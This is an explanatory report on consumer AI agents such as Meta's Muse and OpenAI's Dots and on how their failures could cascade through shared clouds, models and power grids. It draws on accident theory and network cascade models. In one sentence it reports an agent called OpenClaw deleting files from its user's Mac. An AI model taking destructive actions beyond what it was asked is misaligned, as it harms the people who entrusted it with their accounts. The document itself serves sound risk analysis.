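# Interacting consumer AI agents and the risk of cascading failures across connected devices

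## Consumer AI agents, connected devices and cascading failure

A consumer AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions for a private person, such as buying, booking, sending messages or operating devices. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can log in to a shop, fill the basket and ask the user only to approve the purchase. A connected device is a physical product, anything from a thermostat to a robotaxi, that depends on a network link for some of its functions. Agents and connected devices increasingly depend on the same data centres, AI models, prices and power grids. This could lead to a cascading failure, in which one part's breakdown or reaction causes others to fail in turn. It is unclear how far a small fault could spread this way, and when the result would be more than a nuisance.

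Two products brought such agents to a mass audience in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September, and OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that both give each user's agent its own computer in the company's cloud, so the agent can keep working after the user closes the app. The agents mostly run errands. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent noticing that a television has dropped $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The agent looks up the shop's refund rules and files a claim once the user agrees. Muse can order groceries or telephone a customer service line, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

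### One request, step by step

In this example, a woman on her way home types to her agent, "Have the house warm by six, and order the usual groceries." The steps below are based on published descriptions of Muse and Dots for what happens inside the agent company's systems, and on the usual design of a cloud-connected thermostat for what happens outside them.

1. The woman types her request into a chat app. The phone and the wording are hers alone; the mobile network is not.
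2. The message reaches her agent, which runs on a virtual machine, a software-made computer inside a larger physical one. Muse's virtual machine is private to each person but sits on Meta's own infrastructure, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains. A million users therefore have a million separate machines and one landlord.
3. The agent sends the request to an AI model, and the model returns an action to try, such as reading the calendar. The agent carries it out, reports the result to the model and receives the next action, round and round until the job is done. Every user of the product shares the model. Dots started out on a single one, GPT-6 Astra. By December OpenAI was routing tasks among several, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, which should limit the reach of one bad model update, though all of them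 still come from OpenAI.
4. A permission check comes before any sensitive action. In Muse a separate system called Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. Dots have a check called auto-review and a monitor that can pause an agent. The same rules apply to everyone, so a mistake in them would reach every user. For the same reason, this is a good place to stop a fault that is spreading.
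5. The action leaves for an outside service. The grocery order goes to a shop's website and then to a payment network, and the heating command goes to the thermostat maker's online interface. Shops and device makers often rent their computers from a handful of cloud companies, which is why one fault at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 could disable products from many unrelated firms.
6. The device maker's server confirms that the agent may act for this account and forwards the command. Every owner of that brand of thermostat shares this server, including owners who have never used an agent.
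7. The thermostat turns on the heating. The device stands in one house, but it draws on an electricity or gas network that serves the whole district. If it has a local fallback, meaning an ability to keep its basic functions when the cloud service or agent is unavailable, it will hold its last schedule even when every earlier step has failed.

OpenAI's everyday examples for Dots concern bills, refunds, flats and volunteer rotas, not boilers, but an agent with a browser and saved logins can in principle reach any device whose maker offers a web account. The agent company and the thermostat maker may also rent space in the same data centre without their customers knowing, so two services that look independent can stop at the same time. The sociologist Charles Perrow called the underlying conditions interactive complexity, when parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily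 see, and tight coupling, when there is too little slack for anyone to step in.

### How far the agents had spread by December 2026

CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal Meta data from a few weeks after the launch, counts over 3 million people who gave Muse at least one instruction a week and over 4 million who used it weekly in some way. Loosemore's blog post *Here be dragons* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says that a quarter of about 10 million users, or about 2.5 million people, are active on any given day. These figures come from different weeks and count different things, so they need not conflict. Together they suggest that several million people use Muse regularly.

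Computing costs are limiting that number. Muse is free for most people, and Loosemore writes that Meta will not expand it fully until it has made the service ten times more cost-efficient. He also puts the average purchase at $200, so people are trusting the agent with more than minor purchases. Muse reached Japan in October and, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Britain in November.

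Public information about Dots covers access more than use. At launch, a personal subscriber needed a plan costing $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI added the $20 plan and opened the service to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. News reports of that expansion gave no user count. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly audience at 1.2 billion, but that is a very loose upper bound on the number of Dots users, since Dots requires a paid plan. The cost of running Dots is falling. Forlini reports OpenAI's estimate that one of its newer models does the harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of what GPT-6 Astra costs.

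What an agent can damage depends on the accounts it can act through. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) notes that both Muse and Dots can access emails, logins and calendar events. Dots connect to more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, can work directly on the owner's laptop. They can also fill in saved passwords and, in the United States, pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet keeps card details from the agent. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the user still approves every purchase, and Meta has the same rule for Muse. An approval step slows a fault down because each wrong order waits for a person, but it protects less than it appears to. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex,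 so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them.

Some services already let several people's agents work in the same place. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists a DoorDash tool through which several people's agents can add food to one group cart, and Slack channels where agents work alongside a whole team. The cart is more relevant to households, since Slack is mostly a workplace product. A group cart has a shared budget, so each agent's additions leave less money for the others. Email may come next. OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one into a scheduling thread to find a time that suits everyone. Two people on the same thread could each copy in their own Dot.

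### Four patterns of failure

People tend to use the word "cascade" when many things go wrong together. The word can refer to four different patterns, all of which can be illustrated with a single house.

In a cascading failure, each breakdown causes the next. For example, a thermostat maker's server might stop responding. The home's AI agent, unable to read the temperature, then sends the same query through the smart hub hundreds of times. The hub treats the queries as an attack and locks the account, so the lights and the front door stop responding to commands too.

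In a common-cause failure, many parts fail at once because they share something that broke, not because one passed the fault to another. If the thermostat, doorbell and lights all depend on one data centre and it loses its connection, they all stop, and unplugging the doorbell beforehand would not have kept the lights working.

In a synchronised reaction, many working parts respond to one signal in the same way at the same time, and their combined effect does harm. For example, when the electricity price falls at midnight, a car charger, water heater and tumble dryer all start and together trip the main fuse, although each is doing what its owner wanted. Online services already worry about this pattern on a larger scale. Axios describes companies preparing for large numbers of agents all trying to get the same tickets or restaurant tables, and the restaurant-booking service Resy has warned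 that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its start and strengthens or weakens the original change. An ordinary thermostat creates a weakening loop, because a cold room turns the heating on and the warmth turns it off again. Suppose a couple has two agents. His turns down the central heating whenever the forecast electricity bill rises, and hers switches on an electric heater whenever the study gets cold. The heater raises the forecast, so his agent turns the central heating down further, the study gets colder, and the heater runs longer.

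From outside, the first three patterns can look the same. Imagine that at six on a winter evening ten thousand thermostats of one brand stop responding within five minutes. The owners see identical blank screens in all three of these cases:

| Pattern | What happened at the thermostat maker | What would have kept most homes connected |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading failure | One of ten servers crashed. Each had been running at 92 per cent of capacity, so the remaining nine had to carry 102 per cent and crashed in turn. | Spare capacity. At 80 per cent, the nine would have risen only to 89. |
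| Common-cause failure | The data centre that houses all ten servers lost its network connection. | A second data centre |
| Synchronised reaction | All ten servers were sound. A price change at six led ten thousand agents to send a new setting in the same minute, more than the servers could answer. | A random delay for each agent, spread over half an hour |

These failures need very different remedies, so a wrong diagnosis can lead to a fix that doesn't work. For example, adding servers in the same building would not help with a lost connection. Telling the cases apart takes precise timestamps and often records from several companies. In a cascade, the failures follow the links between the parts, while in a synchronised reaction the surge of requests comes before any fault. The patterns can also occur together. Whatever made the thermostats stop responding, agents that keep retrying add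 to the load on the servers, creating a feedback loop that can outlast the original problem.

### When a failure is systemic

Most agent failures do not spread. Axios recounts how Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. The failure harmed only her. A working test for a "systemic" failure has three parts, all of which must hold. The failure harms people who do not use the product in which it began. It impairs an essential service, such as electricity, water, payments or emergency care. And no single operator can stop it by acting only on the part it controls.

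Car charging shows how a failure can meet some parts of the test but not others. Suppose a district's transformer can supply 100 charging cars, and 200 start at once when the electricity price falls. The transformer fails, and neighbours who own neither a car nor an agent lose power, so the failure has harmed outsiders and interrupted an essential service. If one company's agent controls all 200 cars, that company could have paused them, so the failure is serious but not systemic. If five companies control 40 cars each, none could prevent the failure alone, because pausing its whole fleet would still leave 160 cars charging. The grid company could cut off the district, but that would also cause a blackout.

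This test is strict enough to exclude some serious failures. An outage at a large cloud company can close clinics and stop payments, but it does not count as systemic if that company can end it by repairing its own equipment. The condition about operators is still worth keeping because when one company can end a failure, it is clear who must prepare for it and who should answer for it. Otherwise, rivals have to coordinate in advance, or some authority has to make them.

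The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market, an event with very large consequences even if it is improbable (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025). The test for agents also involves damage to people who never dealt with the firm where it started, as when a bank's failure makes credit scarce for businesses that banked elsewhere. But it does not require collapse, since the loss of power in one district can be enough. A public authority may be able to stop a household failure that no operator can, just as a central bank can lend during a panic that no commercial bank could end alone. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, the paper by Darius and colleagues, uses the term more widely, for harm to a large part of society, and includes slow damage such as the growth of political polarisation through social media. The test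 excludes such damage because nothing fails at a particular moment. The EU's AI Act has its own legal definition, tied to the most capable general-purpose models.

As of early December 2026, no systemic failure that began with consumer agents was on record. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy" and warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to bad results overall. The evidence for this danger is therefore indirect, drawn from the theory of industrial accidents, the mathematics of networks, records of device outages and of markets where pricing programs interacted, simulations, experiments with groups of agents, observation of personal agents online, and experts' scenarios. Outage reports can document real harm to households but usually involve no agents, while laboratory experiments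 involve agents but often simulate the people and the money.

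## Accident theory: interactive complexity and tight coupling

Accident theory gives the most general reason to worry about networks of agents and devices. Charles Perrow began developing the theory after he was asked in 1979 to write a paper on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident, even if everyone involved tries hard to be safe, because of the way their parts connect.

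### Perrow's chart

Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and by how much slack they have. In a linear system, a failure affects the next step in a way operators expect, as when a jam halfway along an assembly line stops the work further down. Interactions are complex when a failure can affect an unexpected part of the system. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can disrupt the earlier one. The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001) lists several signs of complexity, including parts that serve many others, feedback loops, controls that affect one another, and instruments that measure indirectly.

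A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps cannot be delayed or reordered, only one method works, and the only spares or substitutes are those the designers provided. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. If a university lecturer falls ill, for example, a colleague can take the class or the students can come back next week.

The two dimensions give a chart with four cells:

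| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways. A failure spreads fast, but people can understand it. | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft. A failure can spread before anyone understands it. |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing. People can see the failure and have time to fix it. | Universities, research firms. Failures are puzzling, but there is time to work them out. |

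Perrow's argument about complex, tightly coupled systems starts from the fact that any part can fail, including the design, the operators and the written procedures. Designers add safeguards against the failures they foresee, but they can't foresee every combination. A plant with 1,000 valves has 499,500 pairs of valves and about 166 million groups of three. In a linear system, almost all of these combinations are harmless because the parts involved don't affect each other. In a complex system, some will interact in ways that designers didn't expect and operators don't recognise. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads while the operators are still trying to understand it.

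Perrow called the result a system accident, or a normal accident. He distinguished it from the much more common component failure accident, in which a part such as a dam wall or an engine component breaks. "Normal" here means built into the system. Such accidents may still be very rare, and his argument includes no estimate of how often they occur.

Perrow's model case was Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light appeared to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. No instrument directly measured the water level in the reactor core. Pressure in a neighbouring vessel was rising, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do. Over half of the core melted. Perrow counted four failures that had combined to cause the accident, and the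 staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

The plant also left them very little time. Perrow's earlier article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) notes that the plant's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with about fifteen in another manufacturer's design. The faster-drying design had a commercial advantage because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped. People often choose tight coupling because it saves money.

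### Who should be in control, and whether safeguards help

Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need to be managed in contradictory ways. Complexity calls for decentralised control, because only people close to a small, strange failure have a chance of working out what it is, but tight coupling calls for centralised control, because events move fast and only someone at the top can see the whole system. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for one organisation to do both.

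Household agents present the same problem. Suppose the company running the agents sees electricity demand surging and turns down the heating in a million homes. It cannot know that one of those homes has a newborn baby, and the parents, who do know, cannot see the load on the district's transformer. If the company decides for everyone, it will make bad decisions for some homes, but if every household decides for itself, the transformer may fail.

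Perrow also doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Three Mile Island had installed its misleading light as a safety improvement after an earlier failure of the same valve. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives Chernobyl as another example, since tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. These cases show that a safeguard needs the same scrutiny as any other new part. They don't show that safeguards do more harm than good overall, because nobody has a matching list of the accidents that safeguards prevented.

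### The high-reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. These organisations put safety first, trained constantly, learned from near misses and kept backups for both equipment and people. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), summarised the researchers' belief that organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties".

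Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, responded to Perrow's dilemma about control by arguing that people who train together until they share the same assumptions can act independently but consistently in a crisis. On an aircraft carrier, the Navy's chain of command applies to everyone, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

Sagan then compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since the military was disciplined and had strong reasons to be careful. Sagan still found that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He added that groups within an organisation have their own interests, which often prevented people from learning from accidents or led them to draw the wrong lessons.

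The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and two colleagues disagreed with both schools in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). They point out that the Berkeley group's examples are not in the complex and tightly coupled cell. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers removed the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. This is a strong objection, and it means the high-reliability research offers little guidance on systems without such slack. The carrier example is also weaker than it seems, because the sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one. That restriction may still be useful for agents. A thermostat that can refuse a command from the cloud but cannot issue commands to other devices gives a household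 some local control without adding many new interactions.

Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he took seriously was redundancy, meaning duplicate parts. Engineers can also simplify a system, loosen its coupling or remove the hazard altogether. They don't need to foresee every cause of an accident to limit the damage. Just as a ship carries lifeboats for sinkings of any cause, a thermostat with a local fallback protects a family from a cloud failure that nobody predicted.

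Leveson's own approach begins with the losses people want to avoid. Engineers work out which states of the whole system could lead to those losses, then design controls that keep the system out of them. This covers accidents in which every component works correctly, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced a false touchdown signal. The software shut down the engines in response, as specified, and the spacecraft crashed.

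*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Leveson's ideas to AI, warns that developers often confuse making a product work better with making it safe, and leave consumers responsible for the remaining risks. For example, an agent that books the right restaurant 99.9 per cent of the time is reliable, but that figure does not measure what happens when a million such agents try to book at the same moment.

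### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

The most damaging criticism of the theory is that its concepts are "ill-defined", as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory*. Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement, without a scale for either dimension. One group of experts, for example, used air traffic control as a case of a complex, tightly coupled system with a good safety record, and another group replied that it was loosely coupled. If people can move a system to a different cell after seeing its safety record, they can make the chart fit any record, so it cannot predict accidents.

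Perrow replied in his 2001 article by citing Frank Wolf and Eli Berniker, who had found a way to measure complexity and coupling in petrochemical plants and whose results supported the theory. This is a partial answer, because it shows that measurement is possible in one industry, where engineers have detailed drawings of every plant. No one has equivalent drawings of the links between homes, agents and cloud services.

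Hopkins also objected that the theory covers very few accidents, and Perrow largely agreed. He accepted that the Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, and he later said the same of Fukushima. In each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. If most industrial disasters come from ordinary negligence, a serious failure of consumer agents is also most likely to have an ordinary cause, such as an update that a company released in a hurry.

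Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, went further and argued that management failures explain even Perrow's model case. There is good evidence for this. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, a valve of the type that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. The memo was still circulating within the company when the reactor at Three Mile Island melted down.

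Perrow's answer was that warnings look clear only afterwards. American nuclear operators were filing about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and the staff who handled the memo had other matters that seemed more urgent. He also noted that when the manufacturer finally sent out new instructions, they proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the manufacturer had to return to something close to the old ones. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) offers an interpretation between Perrow's and Hopkins's, in which years of improvised workarounds had become standard practice at the plant. Hopkins seems right that a better-run company would have passed on the warning about the valve, but the trouble with the new instructions suggests that better communication would not have been enough.

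Perrow drew another lesson from the lost memo. A single nuclear plant is tightly coupled, but the industry was loosely coupled, so a fault in one plant could not damage another, and a warning from one could easily fail to reach the others. Companies that sell agents may be worse off, because rivals that rent the same cloud can suffer the same fault but have commercial reasons not to tell each other about near misses. The position is better within one company, which can see what is happening to all its users at once.

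### From reactors to software and AI

In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul applied a similar idea to software. He argued that as programs become more connected and more widely distributed, they will increasingly misbehave in ways hard to predict from the behaviour of their parts. He was writing about operating systems and networks, long before AI agents.

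One of his examples is the Ethernet capture effect, which Brown University students summarised in *11/3 Reviews* (2009). When two computers on a shared cable transmit at the same moment, their messages collide, and each waits a random time before trying again. The computer that gets through goes back to choosing from a short range of waiting times, while the other must choose from a longer range because it has just failed. The first computer will therefore probably win the next collision too. One machine can hold the cable for a long time even though both follow the rules exactly.

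This accident involved no broken component, but it was mild. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby observed that most of Mogul's examples involve slow or unfair service and only a few involve outright failure. He also suspected that "emergent" often just means unexpected. Mogul's cases therefore support Perrow's claims about complexity better than his claims about catastrophe. As for coupling, Perrow remarked that universities have time to spare when something goes wrong. A researcher at CAIDA, an Internet research group, commented that nothing on the Internet can safely rely on having that time.

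In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018) applies the whole theory to AI. He argues that AI systems are complex because people cannot fully see how they reach their decisions, and tightly coupled because they act quickly and often connect to large networks such as the Internet of Things. Nuclear engineers can study a near miss, but the opacity of some AI systems may make it unclear what a near miss would look like. Maas also repeats Perrow's warning about safeguards, arguing that monitoring software and automatic shut-offs add parts that can fail quietly, and that they may lead people to trust the system too much.

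Maas makes an exception for systems in which human organisations act on the AI's output slowly enough to catch mistakes. It covers much of what consumer agents do today, since Muse and Dots ask before buying anything, but it does not cover a heating schedule or charging rule that the owner approved once and then forgot.

A newer worry is that companies will use agents to repair the systems that other agents depend on. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that this will work in many cases, but that the agents will eventually meet a fault they cannot fix and make it worse by trying. The engineers who step in would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' actions, possibly while the agents are still attempting repairs. This prediction closely follows Perrow's reasoning.

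A loose reading of Maas would put nearly every AI product in the dangerous cell, because nearly every AI product is opaque and fast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI system should describe the actual interactions. Darius and colleagues list "strong coupling" as a risk of interacting AI, but unlike Perrow, they use the term to mean agents that are too close and too similar. A thousand identical agents may all make the same mistake, but they are still loosely coupled in Perrow's sense if each owner has a day to correct it.

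### One home and a million homes

A single home with an agent belongs in the complex and loose cell, near the university. It is complex because the owner, the agent, the smart hub and the thermostat's own schedule can all change the heating, and because the information is often indirect. When an agent reports that it has turned on the heating, this may mean only that the manufacturer's server accepted the command, much as the light at Three Mile Island showed only that the valve had received a signal. The home is loosely coupled because a house takes hours to get cold, and the owner can use the wall switch, put on a jumper or ring the shop about missing groceries. There are exceptions, such as a home with a breathing machine that depends on mains electricity.

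A million homes that share a model, a cloud service and a price signal form a more complex system, because each shared part serves many others at once. Their agents can also affect one another without direct contact. If many of them move their charging to a cheap hour, they may raise the price in that hour, and all the agents then respond to the new price.

Coupling depends on how quickly a fault does harm relative to how quickly someone can stop it. When one car starts charging at the wrong moment, the owner can unplug it in the morning, having lost perhaps a few dollars. When 200 cars overload the district's transformer, it may fail while the owners are asleep. Each home is still loosely coupled, since its owner can unplug the car, but the population is tightly coupled because the owners cannot act together in time.

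The same million homes can be loosely coupled for other purposes. If a bad update makes every agent order twice as much milk, the approval step will catch many of the orders, and the shops will have hours to cancel others before the vans leave. Tight coupling is most likely where agents act without asking and the supply of a shared resource, such as electricity, has to match demand from moment to moment.

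Perrow himself gave a reason to doubt that populations are so fragile. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together and bring down banks, power plants and traffic systems. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that his theory fits single, hard-wired systems, such as a nuclear plant, and that the links between such systems may be loose, with many alternative routes when one fails. Extensive repairs beforehand and a very alert public had also helped. A million homes using one company's agent are more like a single system than the world's computers were in 1999, because they share one model and one set of permission rules. The resemblance is weaker if the homes use agents from five companies, unless all five companies rent the same cloud.

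Real outages could show that this placement is wrong. Before an outage, the agent companies, device makers and grid operators would list the failures they expect if a shared service stops or sends out a wrong value. If several outages, some on busy winter evenings, produced only the listed failures, the interactions would be closer to linear than complex. If most homes also kept their basic functions, and the trouble ended as soon as the shared service recovered, the population would be loosely coupled. The judgement about single homes would be wrong if people regularly came to harm before they could reach a switch. A few years without a major accident would not settle the matter, because Perrow expected system accidents to be rare even in nuclear plants.

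## Mathematical models of cascades in networks

Perrow's chart has no scale, so it can't show how close a system is to serious trouble. Researchers use network models to try to calculate when a few failures will grow into many. They represent the system as nodes, such as agents, devices or servers, and the links between them, then add a rule for how one failure causes another.

### The branching number

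The simplest model ignores the shape of the network. It uses only the branching number, R, which is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If R is 0.5, one failed agent causes half a failure on average, that half causes a quarter, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. When R rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a hundred failures directly cause 99 more instead of 90, but the expected damage grows tenfold. A new dependency that hardly matters when R is low could therefore do great harm when R is already near 1.

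The formula applies to a single initial failure. If a bad update disables 1,000 agents at once and R is 0.5, the expected total is 2,000 failures. Even when R is zero and failures don't spread, a common cause such as a bad update can disable a very large number of agents.

Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. Suppose the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, as is usual for counts of rare, independent events. Then 61 per cent of faults cause no further failures when R is 0.5, and 37 per cent when R is 0.99. The expected total number of failures is fifty times larger in the second case, but a handful of incidents, most of them tiny, could come from either system.

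When R is above 1, the sum has no limit. Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues (2006) explain in *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* that such a cascade can still die out by chance. Otherwise it tends to grow exponentially until no parts are left to fail or something restrains it, such as operators cutting off some customers to relieve the grid. At R = 1.2, with the same kind of randomness, about 69 per cent of cascades that start from one failure die out, so even a system with R above 1 will produce mostly limited incidents.

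Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, measured R on a real network using ten years of records from a North American electricity company, covering 8,864 automatic power line outages. They assigned successive outages to the same cascade if they were no more than an hour apart, and started a new stage after any gap of more than a minute. This gave 5,227 cascades, one of which lasted 110 stages. The first stages contained 6,254 outages and the second stages 1,143, so each first-stage outage led to 0.18 more on average. In later stages the figure rose to 0.38, 0.52 and eventually about 0.75, presumably because each lost line weakened the rest of the grid.

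Over all stages, R averaged 0.29, because most cascades ended almost immediately. That average would badly understate the danger in a cascade that had already lasted several stages. When R is 0.75, each outage leads to an expected total of four, counting itself. Dobson and Carreras concluded that reducing R in the early stages does most to prevent long cascades. For agents, this favours circuit breakers that act on the first signs of spread, even if some of those signs turn out to be false alarms.

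The method relies on timing alone, so if a storm brings down three lines in half an hour, they count as a cascade even though no line caused another to fail. It could also miscount failures among agents that share a cloud company, if an outage there made them fail at about the same time.

### Thresholds: the Watts model

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), a node fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches a threshold, φ. If φ is 0.18, one failed neighbour is enough to make a node with five neighbours fail, because one in five is 20 per cent, but a node with six neighbours survives because one in six is about 17 per cent.

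Watts called a node "vulnerable" if one failed neighbour is enough to bring it down, which means that it has no more than 1/φ neighbours. A single failure can spread across a large network only if the vulnerable nodes link up into a cluster that reaches across it. The tipping point comes when

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ = z

Here pₖ is the share of nodes with k neighbours, ρₖ is the chance that such a node is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. The factor k appears because a failure travelling along a link is more likely to reach a well-connected node, and k − 1 is the number of links by which it can leave. Dividing the left side by z gives the branching number for the start of the cascade, so the condition is again R = 1.

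Adding links to a network first helps a failure spread and then holds it back. In a random network with a threshold of 0.18, the formula gives an R of about 0.5 when nodes average half a neighbour each, 1.9 when they average three, and 0.3 when they average eight. R is low at first because nodes have too few neighbours to pass the failure on to, and it falls again because one failed neighbour is usually too small a share of a node's neighbours to reach the threshold. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the rule of thumb that large cascades are possible when the threshold is below one divided by the average number of neighbours.

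Cascades become rare near the upper limit, but the few that occur are very large. Watts simulated networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 neighbours, starting each trial with one failed node. Only one cascade in 1,000 trials became large, and it spread to the whole network, although its initial failure looked no different from those in the other 999 trials.

For consumer agents, a rule based on the share of contacts that have changed fits imitation better than breakdown. An agent might switch to another grocery shop when a fifth of the agents it hears from have switched. Extra contacts would then make it more stable, because each one has less influence. But a thermostat that needs its login service, weather feed and maker's server all at once fails if any one of them does, whatever share still works, and each added service is another way for it to fail. Agents built on language models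 may not follow a pure share rule either. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that the number of contacts matters as well as the fraction.

Watts also found that more varied thresholds make a network less stable, because the most easily triggered nodes start the cascade. A mix of agents with high and low thresholds could therefore be more fragile than identical agents with the same average threshold. This complicates the common advice to have people use different agents, though variety still protects against one bad update reaching everyone.

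### Spare capacity: the Motter–Lai model

In the ten-server example, each server that crashed left more work for the others. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, also published in 2002, modelled this kind of failure on a whole network. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route between them. The load on a node, L, is the number of shortest routes that pass through it. Its capacity is

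C = (1 + α)L

where α is its spare capacity. An α of 0.2 means that a node can carry 20 per cent more than its normal load. When a node fails, the traffic takes new routes, any node pushed above its capacity fails too, and the calculation repeats until no node is overloaded.

Motter and Lai tested this on networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few had far more links than the rest. When α was 0.2, removing the single busiest node shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. When α was 1, so that every node could carry twice its initial load, the loss was still over 20 per cent. Random failures usually did little damage, since a randomly chosen node probably carries little load. In a network where every node had exactly three links, an α of just 0.05 prevented cascades.

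Whether a system survives a failure depends on how it spreads its load as well as on its spare capacity. The ten equally loaded servers would survive the loss of one with an α of just over 0.11. If one server normally did half the work, its failure would double the load on the other nine, and they would need an α of 1. A million households that all send their requests through one company's agent resemble the second case, unless that company has divided its service into parts that can fail separately.

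The overload may also appear far from the original fault. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) used a version of the same model in which links fail, and found that the next link to fail could be in a distant part of the network. If a shop's website broke, agents could send thousands of orders to a rival whose engineers had no reason to expect them.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that a few connections between power grids reduce the largest cascades within each grid, because spare capacity in neighbouring grids absorbs excess load. Too many connections make large cascades more frequent again, because overloads spread more easily between grids and the connections themselves add load. Larger networks also cause bigger cascades in smaller ones, so each owner has a reason to build more capacity than its neighbours.

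### Mutual dependence: the Buldyrev model

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, *Nature*, 2010) models two networks that depend on each other. Each node in network A has one partner in network B, and if either partner fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it is cut off from the largest connected group in its own network. The model starts by removing some nodes from A. Their partners in B fail, which breaks B into pieces and cuts more nodes off from its largest connected group. The partners of those nodes then fail in A, and the damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

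For random networks with an average of k links per node, the linked pair can survive only if the share of nodes left after the initial removal is at least 2.4554/k, compared with 1/k for a single network. If k is 4, a single network keeps a large working group until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes, but the linked pair collapses after losing 39 per cent. The working part of a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing as the initial damage increases. In the linked pair, when k is 4, about 31 per cent of the nodes still work at the threshold, and slightly more damage reduces that to zero.

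An operator might get little warning even after the cascade has begun. In the preprint of the paper, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) traced cascades in networks of 128,000 nodes that had lost almost exactly the critical number of nodes. The share of working nodes stayed nearly level for many stages. Then the cascade stopped in some of the simulated networks, while others collapsed completely. Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, connect this plateau to the branching number, R. At the critical point, each failing node at first brings down one other on average (R = 1), so the operator would see failures continue at a steady rate.

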